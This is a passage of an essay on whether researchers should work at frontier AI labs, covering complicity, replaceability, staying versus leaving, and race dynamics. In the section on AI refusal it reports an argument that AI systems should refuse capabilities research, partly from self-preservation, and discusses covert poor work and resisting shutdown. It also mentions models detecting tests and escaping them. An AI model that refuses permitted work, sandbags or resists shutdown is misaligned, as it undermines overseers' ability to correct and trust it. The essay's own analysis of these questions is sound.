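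Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), tried to rebut both excuses. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit replies that they killed him together, and that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. If several labs would each have built a deadly system, their employees therefore can't excuse themselves by saying that another lab would have built one anyway.

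It is hard to decide who belongs to the group. Parfit picks the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If thousands of qualified people are waiting for every job, that group has to include many of them, even though they have done nothing yet. Parfit's principle is also more useful as an explanation of why the group acts wrongly than as a guide for one member when the others won't stop. It applies only if the group does harm, and a researcher who expects superintelligence to save lives will deny that the group does.

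### Degrees of complicity

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the physician Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin work out how much blame a helper deserves for someone else's wrong by multiplying three things: how bad the wrong is, how far the helper acted knowingly and voluntarily, and how much the help contributed. They add more blame if the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A contribution can count even if the wrong could have happened without it.

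Treating complicity as a matter of degree suits a large company better than a simple verdict of guilty or innocent. A pretraining engineer who knows the danger and wants to win the race would score high on every factor, while someone who designs the company's website would contribute little. Being replaceable might reduce the engineer's contribution but wouldn't eliminate it. Complicity can also be the right choice. A doctor who treats a torture victim may enable the torturers to continue, and may still be right to treat him. A safety researcher might defend her job in a similar way.

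But Lepora and Goodin's factors have no natural units. If the wrong is the death of everyone, multiplying by its badness could make even the website designer gravely complicit, and the method provides no cutoff. They also assume that somebody else commits the main wrong. The people who train a dangerous model are arguably committing it themselves, so complicity may be too mild a charge for them.

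### What the replacement leaves behind

The factual claim needs more care than Hinton's excuse gives it. If a researcher refuses a job, the change in the field's capabilities research is

reduction = (her work − the replacement's work) + the capabilities work the replacement would otherwise have done

Suppose a researcher who refuses would have produced 10 units of research a year, and her replacement produces 8. If he comes from a bank, the field loses only 2 units. If he comes from a rival lab, where he was also producing 8, and the rival can't replace him, the field loses all 10. The rival will probably hire someone too, so the loss depends on where the last person hired comes from. If that person leaves safety research, safety research loses 8 units, unless the researcher who refused takes it up herself.

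Labs also won't fill every vacancy. When people withdraw from a profession, pay rises, which attracts newcomers but also leads employers to manage with fewer staff. If newcomers and employers respond equally strongly to pay, employers replace about half of the workers who left.

A simple formula shows what this might mean for the pace of AI. The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement:

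progress = (researchers)^0.4 × (computing power)^0.6

If 100 of 1,000 equally good researchers leave and nobody replaces them, the first term falls to 0.9^0.4, or about 0.96. Progress slows by about 4 percent, so a year's progress takes about 16 days longer. If half of them are replaced, progress slows by about 2 percent, and a year's progress takes about a week longer. If a single researcher leaves for good and nobody replaces them, a year's progress takes about three and a half hours longer.

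That is a tiny effect, but Parfit also warned against ignoring tiny effects on very large numbers of people. Suppose those 1,000 researchers were the whole field, superintelligence carried a 50 percent risk of extinction, and safety research removed a tenth of the risk every year. Delaying superintelligence by three and a half hours would then prevent about 160,000 expected deaths. But if superintelligence could prevent nearly all deaths, about 25,000 people it could have saved would die during the delay. With a starting risk of 1 percent, the delay would prevent only about 3,200 expected deaths, and those 25,000 people would still die. So one person's refusal can matter a great deal, but whether it does good or harm depends on the same disputed estimates as the larger decision to slow down.

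### How much does progress depend on researchers?

In the illustration, the exponent 0.4 means that losing 1 percent of researchers slows progress by about 0.4 percent. Nobody has measured the true figure well. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give one way to infer it from what labs spend. A lab that wants the most progress for its money should keep shifting its budget until the last dollar spent on researchers achieves as much as the last dollar spent on computing. With the formula above, this happens when

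researchers' exponent = spending on researchers ÷ (spending on researchers + spending on computing)

They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up around a third of the cost of training models, which suggests an exponent of about 0.33. But that estimate leaves out many experiments that never led to a product, and those may have used most of the labs' research computing. Counting them would probably lower the exponent. The method also assumes that labs know how best to divide their spending, and if they don't, it shows only what they believe.

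Ryan Greenblatt guesses a higher figure, 0.55, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible. But his estimate is for the same employees working faster, and he thinks adding employees helps much less, so his figures are probably too high for a change in headcount.

| Basis of the estimate | Exponent | 100 of 1,000 leave | Half of them are replaced |
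|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 0.40 | 4.1% slower | 2.0% slower |
| Share of training cost, from Cunningham and colleagues | 0.33 | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| Redwood Research, low | 0.30 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| Redwood Research, best guess | 0.55 | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| Redwood Research, high | 0.70 | 7.1% | 3.5% |

Greenblatt's exponents apply only to improvements in algorithms, which he thinks account for about two-thirds of AI progress. The rest comes from training with more computing power, which continues when researchers leave. On his best guess, overall progress would therefore slow by about 3.8 percent instead of 5.6 percent.

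Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes even more to algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that algorithms have contributed most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This suggests that research matters more than the size of the final training run. But he also considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. His essay is therefore evidence that research determines how fast capabilities grow, but not that people contribute most of that research.

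The formula may also be wrong about how easily computing power can replace researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this using data on staff, pay and computing from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Economists call the measure the elasticity of substitution. It is zero if neither input can make up for the other, and the formula above assumes it is 1. One version of their model gave 2.58, meaning labs can replace researchers with computing quite easily. Another version, which allowed for experiments needing more computing power as models grow, gave roughly zero. They had only 27 yearly observations and had to guess several of the figures they used.

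The two answers give similar results if a few researchers leave but very different ones if most do. If 900 of the 1,000 researchers left, progress would slow by 60 percent in the illustration and by about 44 percent with an elasticity of 2.58. With an elasticity of zero, it could slow by 90 percent if the lab had no researchers to spare. If computing power was already the bottleneck, the first few departures would not slow progress.

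Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that labs have been doubling or tripling their staff every year. At that rate, losing a tenth of its researchers sets a lab back by five to eight weeks of hiring. Declining to join a lab can therefore matter as much as leaving one.

### How scarce are the best researchers?

All of this treats researchers as interchangeable, which they aren't. If the 100 who left had been doing 30 percent of the work, progress in the illustration would slow by 13 percent instead of 4. Employers act as if a few people are hard to replace. In June 2025, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. But these offers reflect what one lab expects to gain by hiring people away from another, which may be much more than the field would lose without them.

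Biology offers better evidence. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) found that after 112 eminent life scientists died unexpectedly, their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and stayed down. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that outsiders then published more in the dead scientists' fields. If AI is similar, a star's refusal will reduce her collaborators' output, but outsiders with different ideas may make up much of the loss.

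A star researcher's most valuable skill may be research taste, the ability to choose good problems and experiments and to interpret the results. Taste is hard for employers to judge. Anthropic built a test of which safety research proposal is better in each of 92 pairs, and estimates that human researchers agree with the answer key 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A lab that loses someone with excellent taste might therefore struggle to recognise an equally good replacement.

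### Is AI making refusal less powerful?

The next replacement may not be a person. Whether this weakens a human refusal depends on how AI enters the work.

If AI makes each researcher faster, researchers lose no leverage, because losing a tenth of them still removes a tenth of the accelerated work, however large the speedup. Thomas Kwa (2026), of METR, estimated the speedup from the eightfold rise in code that Anthropic reported. If coding took up half of the researchers' time and AI helped with nothing else, their research output would rise by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa's best guess is 2.5, because some of the code may be padding or barely useful. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

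Researchers have less leverage when AI can do their work. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and AI agents that do the work of another 9,000. If 100 researchers leave, the lab loses 1 percent of its research labour, and in this example its progress slows by only 0.4 percent.

A third possibility is that AI takes over most research tasks but can't do the rest, so the pace of research depends on the people who can. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research this way, with the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinking as the technology improves. As long as any of these tasks remains essential, the people who do it may have more power to slow the work than before, but they lose that power once AI can do all the tasks.

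Research taste has been the most obvious candidate for such a task. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of it in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. A model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran them on a single chip for up to 40 hours. They gave 24 human experts the same agent and chip time, and kept the best human attempt at each problem. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as those best attempts (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14 months.

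On this evidence, a lab could already replace much of an expert's judgement about experiments. But the models' final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems in advance, and the problems gave quick, clear feedback. The researchers didn't test whether a model can decide which problems are worth solving, so people may still have an advantage there.

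Evidence from inside the labs is harder to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI assistance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a lab whose researchers work faster will also buy more computing power for their experiments. When he counts that computing power separately, AI's share of the speed-up falls from 80 percent to less than half. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating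 AI research right now*, thinks it already has.

Even a dramatic acceleration doesn't mean labs can do without people. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for AI progress to keep speeding up with no additional researchers or computing power, each one-point gain on a common index of AI capability would have to make research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which its models gained 16 points. That is about 9 percent per point if spread evenly, and the staff probably overestimated the effect. The productivity gain per point seems to be rising, though, so labs may need new recruits for only a limited time.

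Human refusal therefore seems to be losing leverage, fastest in coding and running experiments. A researcher who plans to refuse only when the danger becomes obvious may find that AI already does her job. The people who choose research problems, approve training runs and oversee AI agents will probably keep their leverage longer. Kaplan writes that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and a lab that follows this rule will still need people willing to do the overseeing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how much of their research AI performs. Employees could also use that figure to judge roughly how much their refusal still matters.

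### Could AI systems refuse instead?

AI systems may end up doing the research themselves, and David Manheim argues in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* that they should refuse any of it that isn't overwhelmingly about safety. He addresses his argument partly to the systems themselves. He thinks current models lack the independence to act on it, but that any system able to direct its own research would also understand its incentives. He expects companies to shape each new generation to suit themselves, and the fastest-moving companies to take the least care. He argues that a model that helps is building a replacement rather than improving itself, and that the company will then discard it. Even a system that cared nothing for people, he adds, might fare badly in an uncontrolled race.

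Manheim raises two objections himself. A company can retrain or punish a model that refuses until it complies. AI systems may also fail to coordinate, just as people have. Coordination is less of a problem inside one lab, where thousands of agents may be copies of a single model. If that model refuses, they all do, and the lab loses a large part of its workforce at once. But the lab can switch to another model in minutes, which makes an AI system far easier to replace than George. Something similar happened in TasteVal, where Opus 5.5 and another Claude model refused one of the eight problems. Jaffe and Sherburn recorded the refusals as missing data and tested other models on that problem.

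A more serious objection is that Manheim appeals partly to self-preservation. A system that refused to build its successor because it wanted to survive might also resist being switched off, which is what safety researchers are trying to prevent. An open refusal at least lets people see what the system is doing and overrule it. A system that pretended to cooperate while doing poor work would be much more dangerous, and developers couldn't trust its safety research either. Such a system would also have to decide which work counts as safety research, and human researchers still disagree about that.

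People can get some of the same benefit by making the decision themselves. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period works whatever the model's motives, but the company can end the policy whenever it wants.

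## Should a worried researcher stay at the lab or leave?

A researcher who is easy to replace still has to decide where she can do the most good. Her managers will no longer hear her objections if she leaves, but her staying may reassure people who ought to be worried. In September 2026, two Anthropic employees publicly agreed about the danger, but one left and the other stayed.

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he resigned in a series of posts on X, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" and saying he was leaving the industry. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he agreed with Coxon about the danger, but he did not resign.

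### Why Coxon left and Hubinger stayed

Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it, but not fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Nolan reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as responsible.

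In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. But he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing on. His argument is therefore a prediction about incentives, based on only four months at Anthropic. A colleague who expects the company to withstand the pressure could accept all his facts and stay.

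Coxon's other reason was that he thought no private company should make this decision alone, an objection that better alignment research would not answer. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that he wrote that the last stage should not be "launched from a private company's Slack", and that a remedy might require a temporary ban on improving models.

Hubinger said less about his reasons. He wrote that Anthropic is trying its best, and on his forum profile he calls the company "very good" and notes that he works there. His job suggests more of a reason to stay. The profile lists him as head of alignment stress-testing, and one of that team's main duties is to find places where Anthropic may be making a mistake about safety. In *evhub's Shortform*, a discussion thread he keeps, he invited strangers to name such mistakes. He said he would read every answer but probably not reply, in case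 he revealed something private.

One person who replied doubted that the team would ever challenge the beliefs Anthropic's strategy depends on. Outsiders can't easily tell, because most of what Hubinger argues inside the company stays private. His public admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is some evidence that he can contradict the company's preferred account without losing his position.

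### What a careful person can do inside

Researchers at a lab see its models before anyone else. Coxon told Axios that models detecting when someone is testing them is now "just a daily fact" of working with them. Outsiders learn such things later and depend on the company for access. Several people in Hubinger's thread asked Anthropic to give outside evaluators more access. Anthropic has since given METR enough to assess how much AI speeds up the company's research, so the insiders' advantage is large but not absolute.

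The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the fullest defence of joining. He left Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. He agrees with Coxon about almost everything. He puts the probability that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He doesn't think the benefits of superintelligence currently justify building it. In his view, the only viable justification is that someone else might build it anyway.

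Carlsmith joined a lab because he thought he might do more good there than anywhere else, and because he wanted to see how the decisions he had written about for years are made. He admits that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey the documents telling them how to behave, which better wording would not prevent. But a system that obeys can also cause a disaster, as in the story of King Midas, whose wish was granted exactly as he phrased it. He also expects these documents to matter in ways nobody has foreseen.

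Some people think Anthropic does more harm than good by adding to the race, and that nobody should work for such an organisation. Carlsmith guesses that it does more good, because a frontier lab can do things that others can't, such as provide credible evidence of danger, but he is less sure of this than he would like. He also doubts that the company's overall effect settles whether he should work there. He thinks that depends on whether his own work does good, and he knows people who seem to him to do good at worse institutions. This reasoning is fair, provided he also counts how his presence affects the company's reputation and recruitment.

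Others told Carlsmith that worried people can do the most good by campaigning for restraint, which companies have strong reasons to resist. Carlsmith supports restraint, but he points out that a pause only provides time, and someone has to use that time to learn how to make AI systems safe. He thinks people inside a lab can also push it to support regulation.

When cautious researchers leave a lab, their replacements may be less cautious. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 300 would object to a reckless training run. If 100 of those objectors resign and only 10 of their 100 replacements share their views, 210 objectors are left. To get back to 300, the resignations would have to persuade 90 of the other 790 employees, or about one in nine. These numbers are invented, but they show why a quiet departure can leave a lab more reckless, while one that persuades colleagues may not.

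### What staying does for the lab

A company with a respected safety team can tell regulators and recruits that careful people are working on the problem. Carlsmith accepts that his joining Anthropic signals some endorsement, and he published his disagreements with the company partly to limit that signal. He is more worried about misalignment than he believes most of its staff are, and he might have pushed harder for regulation than the company did. Few employees publish their disagreements, so outsiders are likely to assume that they approve.

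Safety work can also speed up capabilities, and critics say the work of Anthropic's founders did. Before leaving OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, Dario Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. The journalist Karen Hao reports that he turned to language models partly for safety reasons. His group had a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, and wanted a model good enough at conversation to discuss human values. The existing model was too weak, so they built bigger ones.

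Amodei then argued that OpenAI should enlarge its models as fast as possible but delay their release to allow time to make them safe. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. For GPT-3 he wanted to use 10,000 advanced chips at once, when a few dozen counted as a lot. In 2020 he and other future founders of Anthropic published the "scaling laws", which describe how performance improves with more data, computing power and model size. According to Hao, DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3. The training method that began as safety research later helped turn such models into products people would pay for.

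The critics conclude that a group who feared a race did a great deal to start one. Their strongest evidence is that nobody else seemed about to do the same thing. Hao found that Google's executives did not fully commit until OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, which weakens the excuse that progress was inevitable. But Amodei's group had already left OpenAI by then, and had founded Anthropic in 2021 (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Their departure did not stop OpenAI, and it gave the race another competitor. No one knows how much later all this would have happened without them.

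Pay and loyalty may also bias an employee's judgement. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post that advises against joining any frontier lab, warns of "subtle and unsubtle incentives" and says one more researcher probably wouldn't improve the odds much even if she resisted them. A commenter in Hubinger's thread made the point more gently, writing that people who join Anthropic aren't doing anything unethical, but that a workplace influences what its members notice in ways they find hard to track.

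The distortion may make people alarmed rather than complacent. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) describes a "religious energy" at the labs, especially Anthropic, and thinks it leads their staff to overestimate both the pace of progress and the danger. He considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing. If he is right, working at a lab could make people more frightened of superintelligence and more convinced that they must be the ones to build it.

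As a precaution, Carlsmith is trying to arrange his finances so that he could leave Anthropic, or see its shares fall, without hardship. He also agreed with the company before he started that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. He would treat losing his freedom to write as a strong reason to leave. He won't promise to keep his current opinions, since his colleagues might turn out to be right.

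He is vaguer about the largest question, which is when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own. He thinks that time may come, and wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would do it. A reader asked what conditions would make it the right choice, and the essay doesn't say. An employee who means to leave "if things get bad enough" will have to decide what that means while surrounded by friends who are staying. It would be safer to write the conditions down before joining and give a copy to someone outside the lab.

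### It depends on the job

In 2023, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, recommended lab jobs as a way to reduce risk, but warned that some could do substantial harm and that readers should probably avoid certain roles. A year later it had grown more worried, and Koehler (2024) wrote in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that the answer depended on the company and the type of work. The version on 80,000 Hours' site, which describes the industry as of summer 2024, still suggests working at these companies because so much important safety, governance and security work happens there. That advice predates the escape of OpenAI's agents and the arrival of models that write most of a lab's code.

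Pretraining researchers have the weakest case for staying, because success in their job means a more powerful model. In his essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger puts the chance that a model acquires dangerous goals during pretraining at 1 to 5 percent, down from an earlier estimate of 5 to 10, since a system trained only to predict text should become a predictor rather than an agent. On this view, dangerous goals arise in later training. But better pretraining makes the resulting agent more capable, so Coxon had reason to feel responsible for what came after pretraining.

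An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities has publicly defended his job. He thinks the world's approach to AI is reckless and that a moratorium of several decades would probably be an improvement. But, much like Amodei, he thinks the good Anthropic can do with its influence outweighs the harm of speeding up the field. His argument fails if Anthropic is no more careful than its competitors, or if its lead mostly makes them develop AI faster.

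Safety researchers have a better case for staying, particularly if their work requires unreleased models and the company lets them publish it. The post addressed to software engineers notes that an employee who makes an important discovery about alignment may have signed an agreement not to take it elsewhere. Its larger complaint is that labs spend most of their resources on building a superintelligence that merely works, when an aligned one would need far more. A safety researcher who can shift some of those resources to alignment does more good than one who only publishes another paper.

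Product engineers rarely make the underlying model more capable, but they bring in the money that pays for the next one, and they have little say over whether to train it. Infrastructure engineers keep the computing clusters running, which speeds up both capabilities and safety experiments. Security specialists are an exception, because a stolen model is dangerous whoever trained it. Protecting the weights is therefore useful even to people who wish the lab had never built the model.

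### Speaking out while employed

Coxon asked lab researchers whether they should put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". He did not ask them to resign, although Nolan describes him as urging other employees to follow his lead. Researchers can call for different conditions while staying in their jobs, and some had been arguing about it for a while.

In 2025 an online debate began with a request that safety researchers at the labs publicly support a ban on building superintelligence. Supporters of the request argued that politicians can't tell whether the danger is real, partly because the scientists closest to it sound so calm. A researcher who says "please stop everyone, including my employer" is harder to ignore than one who says there is "a lot of risk". They thought that even a dozen respected people at one lab could make it easier for others to express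 the same opinion, eventually including the people in charge.

Several employees replied that they would not sign up to this because they did not believe it, so an employee who stays silent does not always privately agree. One at OpenAI, who was glad to be speeding up capabilities, thought the chance of AI killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades was tiny. He opposed a pause because he thought it would deprive people of AI's benefits and let computing power build up until the pause ended, but he would happily support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. A second OpenAI employee opposed a ban but defended a colleague's right to call for one.

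A safety researcher at Google DeepMind gave the most detailed case against speaking out. He thought a ban was politically hopeless and likely to be badly executed. He expected a public statement to either go unnoticed or annoy people whose cooperation he needed, and he would have been shocked if more than 50 of the thousands of lab employees had made one. He preferred to persuade colleagues with internal memos and frightening examples of what current models do. He added that companies commonly control who may talk to journalists and sometimes edit podcast interviews, so audiences should never assume that an employee is saying everything he thinks.

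His main opponent in the debate agreed about the memos. But he thought that if a researcher is allowed to discuss alignment in public only if she leaves out that the whole situation is mad, she is helping to mislead people and should resign and explain why. The DeepMind researcher saw ordinary corporate caution, and he could not judge from it whether the lab was safe.

He is right that most large companies behave this way, but their scientists mostly don't believe their product might kill everyone. If scientists do believe that, the public needs to know. A researcher who opposes bans can defend staying silent about one, but giving the impression that the danger is under control when she believes otherwise is much harder to defend. Her employer's reaction to a single honest sentence about the danger is also a good test of how much influence she has there.

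The pessimism about numbers is now partly out of date. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. So many may have signed because this is a much milder request than a ban. Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, so no company could easily punish other employees for doing the same.

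The Anthropic employee who favoured a moratorium said he voiced such views at work with few social consequences, but suspected that other labs were less tolerant. He also said he would probably quit if many people elsewhere felt as he did and would act on it, but he didn't believe they would.

### What Coxon's resignation changed

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, by paddo's count. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million.

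The three men made somewhat different complaints. Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint was about one company, and he went on to join Anthropic. Sharma, who worked on safeguards, wrote that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and, as Gizmodo quotes him, "a whole series of interconnected crises". That warning gave his readers little to act on. Coxon blamed the race itself, so moving to another lab would have made no sense for him.

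Coxon's message was hardly new, and he acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what AI leaders believe. Paddo thinks it spread because senior colleagues confirmed it, whereas earlier resignations had met with silence. Hubinger was one of them. Joe Benton, a researcher at Anthropic, called the account "broadly accurate", and Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team there, wrote that researchers have only methods that can "nudge AIs towards better behavior". Lichtenberg puts more weight on timing. The public had turned against data centres that spring, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken out of their tests over the summer. He also cites research on cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible the more people repeat it. Cascades can spread true and false warnings equally easily, so 169 million views are not evidence that Coxon is right.

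Coxon had some help drawing attention to his thread. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his first post, and a few AI policy accounts shared the thread almost at once. Lambert calls this opportunistic coordination with the media rather than a mass political campaign. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel is more critical. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he argues that Coxon feared AI before joining a lab and timed his exit for effect, though some of Goertzel's evidence about Coxon's past funding is secondhand. Even if Goertzel is right about the motives, Hubinger, Marks and Benton backed the substance of what Coxon said while they were still working at Anthropic.

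Coxon also got credit for things he did not cause. The table combines the accounts of paddo, Nolan and Lichtenberg with The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*.

| Event in 2026 | Date | Link to the resignation |
|---|---|---|
| Lab employees' letter on pacing | July | Came before it |
| OpenAI starts training a model stronger than Astra | 28 August | Came before it |
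| OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warns that the world is unprepared | 6 or 7 September | Came before it |
| Bernie Sanders proposes to ban superintelligence | By early September | Came before it |
| Hubinger, Marks and Benton support Coxon's account | 8 to 10 September | Direct replies |
| Senator Ted Cruz calls the warning "scary as hell" | Within about two days | Direct reaction |
| A former British minister calls for a treaty, and a Labour MP for a ban on "out-of-control" models | Within about two days | Probably prompted by it |
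| Amodei publishes his essay on pacing | 12 September | Came after it, cause unknown |
| Amodei says he agrees with Coxon more than he disagrees | 13 September | Direct response |

Coxon's departure most clearly affected what people were willing to say. There is no sign that it slowed Anthropic's pretraining, and the company later gave other reasons for delaying its next model. Paddo complains that Amodei accepted the account of the problem, but his essay ruled out the proposed solution of halting training.

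Much of what made Coxon's resignation successful would be outside the control of a researcher who hoped to repeat it. His timing was lucky, and his most important supporters had decided to stay in their jobs. Hubinger's reply was powerful because he still had his job, but he might never have written it if Coxon had not resigned.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) praised Coxon for giving up his Anthropic shares but faulted him for not telling the public what to do. He has since been a little more specific, telling Time that the leading companies should, at a minimum, agree not to accelerate recursive self-improvement. He also said he hopes to work on explaining to people what the world will soon look like. He can now speak freely about the labs, but his knowledge of their unreleased models will soon be out of date.

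## Can one lab or country stop if the others go on?

Jacob Coxon blamed the race for the danger he left behind, and the race makes it hard for companies as well as their employees to stop. A lab whose leaders think superintelligence could kill everyone still expects to lose money, staff and influence if it stops while its rivals continue. Governments also fear losing ground to one another if they stop alone. So whether stopping makes sense depends on what the others do and on what each side believes about the danger.

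### Two kinds of race

In a simple model, two equally strong labs each decide whether to race or hold back without knowing the other's choice. If both hold back, superintelligence arrives later and more safely, and each lab gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. A lab that holds back alone gets 0. The table shows one lab's payoffs, with two possible values for racing alone.

| This lab's choice | Other lab holds back | Other lab races |
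|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if racing alone pays 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if racing alone pays 2 | 2 | 1 |

If racing alone is worth 4 to a lab, both stopping is worth 3, both racing is worth 1, and stopping alone is worth 0, then each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both labs race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to stop don't solve it, because each lab gains by breaking its promise once the other has stopped.

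Now suppose racing is so dangerous that a lab gets only 2 from racing while its rival holds back. A lab that expects its rival to hold back will prefer to do the same, since both then get 3. If it expects its rival to race, it will still race. This is an assurance game, in which a promise to hold back can work if the other side believes it.

A lab's belief about the risk determines which game it thinks it is playing. Let *p* be the probability that racing alone ends in catastrophe, and count a catastrophe as 0. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − p), which drops below 3 once the risk passes 25 percent. But a score of 0 treats extinction as no worse than coming second. If extinction scored −16, racing alone would be worth 4 − 20p, which drops below 3 and changes the game once the risk passes only 5 percent. Evan Hubinger, who estimates the risk at more than 10 percent, would then be in an assurance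 game, while a colleague who put it at 1 percent would see a prisoner's dilemma. If the two ran rival labs, the sceptic would race regardless, and Hubinger's lab, expecting this, would do better by racing too.

Two worried labs may also race if they distrust each other. Let *q* be the chance that the other lab will hold back, and count a catastrophe as 0 again. Holding back is worth 3q on average, and racing is worth 4(1 − p)q + (1 − q). Holding back is therefore better when

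pq > 1/4

A lab that puts the risk from racing at 50 percent has to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival has stopped before it stops too. If it puts the risk at 30 percent, it has to be more than 83 percent sure. These figures depend on invented payoffs, but in general, the less dangerous people think racing is, the more proof they need that the others have stopped.

### How a race wears down safety

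Labs can also keep racing and take less care. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner gets 1 if its AI is safe, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If a rival wins safely, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team finds losing as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins.

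Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety level *s*. The other team can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − d, which is worth about s − d to it. Losing is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The other team will therefore overtake whenever s is greater than d/e, so the leader must keep s at or below d/e to stay ahead. A leader who is 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy (e = 1) avoids disaster only 30 percent of the time. If enmity falls to 0.5, the figure rises to 60 percent, and at 0.3 or below the leader can take every precaution without being overtaken.

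In this model, more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows as the teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much care it must give up to win.

The model makes the strong assumptions that the winner takes everything, that no team can withdraw or make a deal, and that taking more care always slows a team down. But some safety work also makes a product more useful. The model also covers information about teams' capabilities but not about their precautions, and labs that could inspect each other's precautions might agree to keep them up. The result is therefore a reason to worry about publishing who is ahead, but much less of a reason to worry about inspections.

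### A letter that failed and a promise withdrawn

The open letter of March 2023 asked AI labs for a verifiable pause of at least six months. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the letter, but Elon Musk was the only AI company leader who did. No lab paused, and nobody at the time had a way to verify a pause.

Amodei gave a different explanation in September 2026. He wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Those models couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models. If he is right, the failure to pause in 2023 is weak evidence about whether labs could stop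 now.

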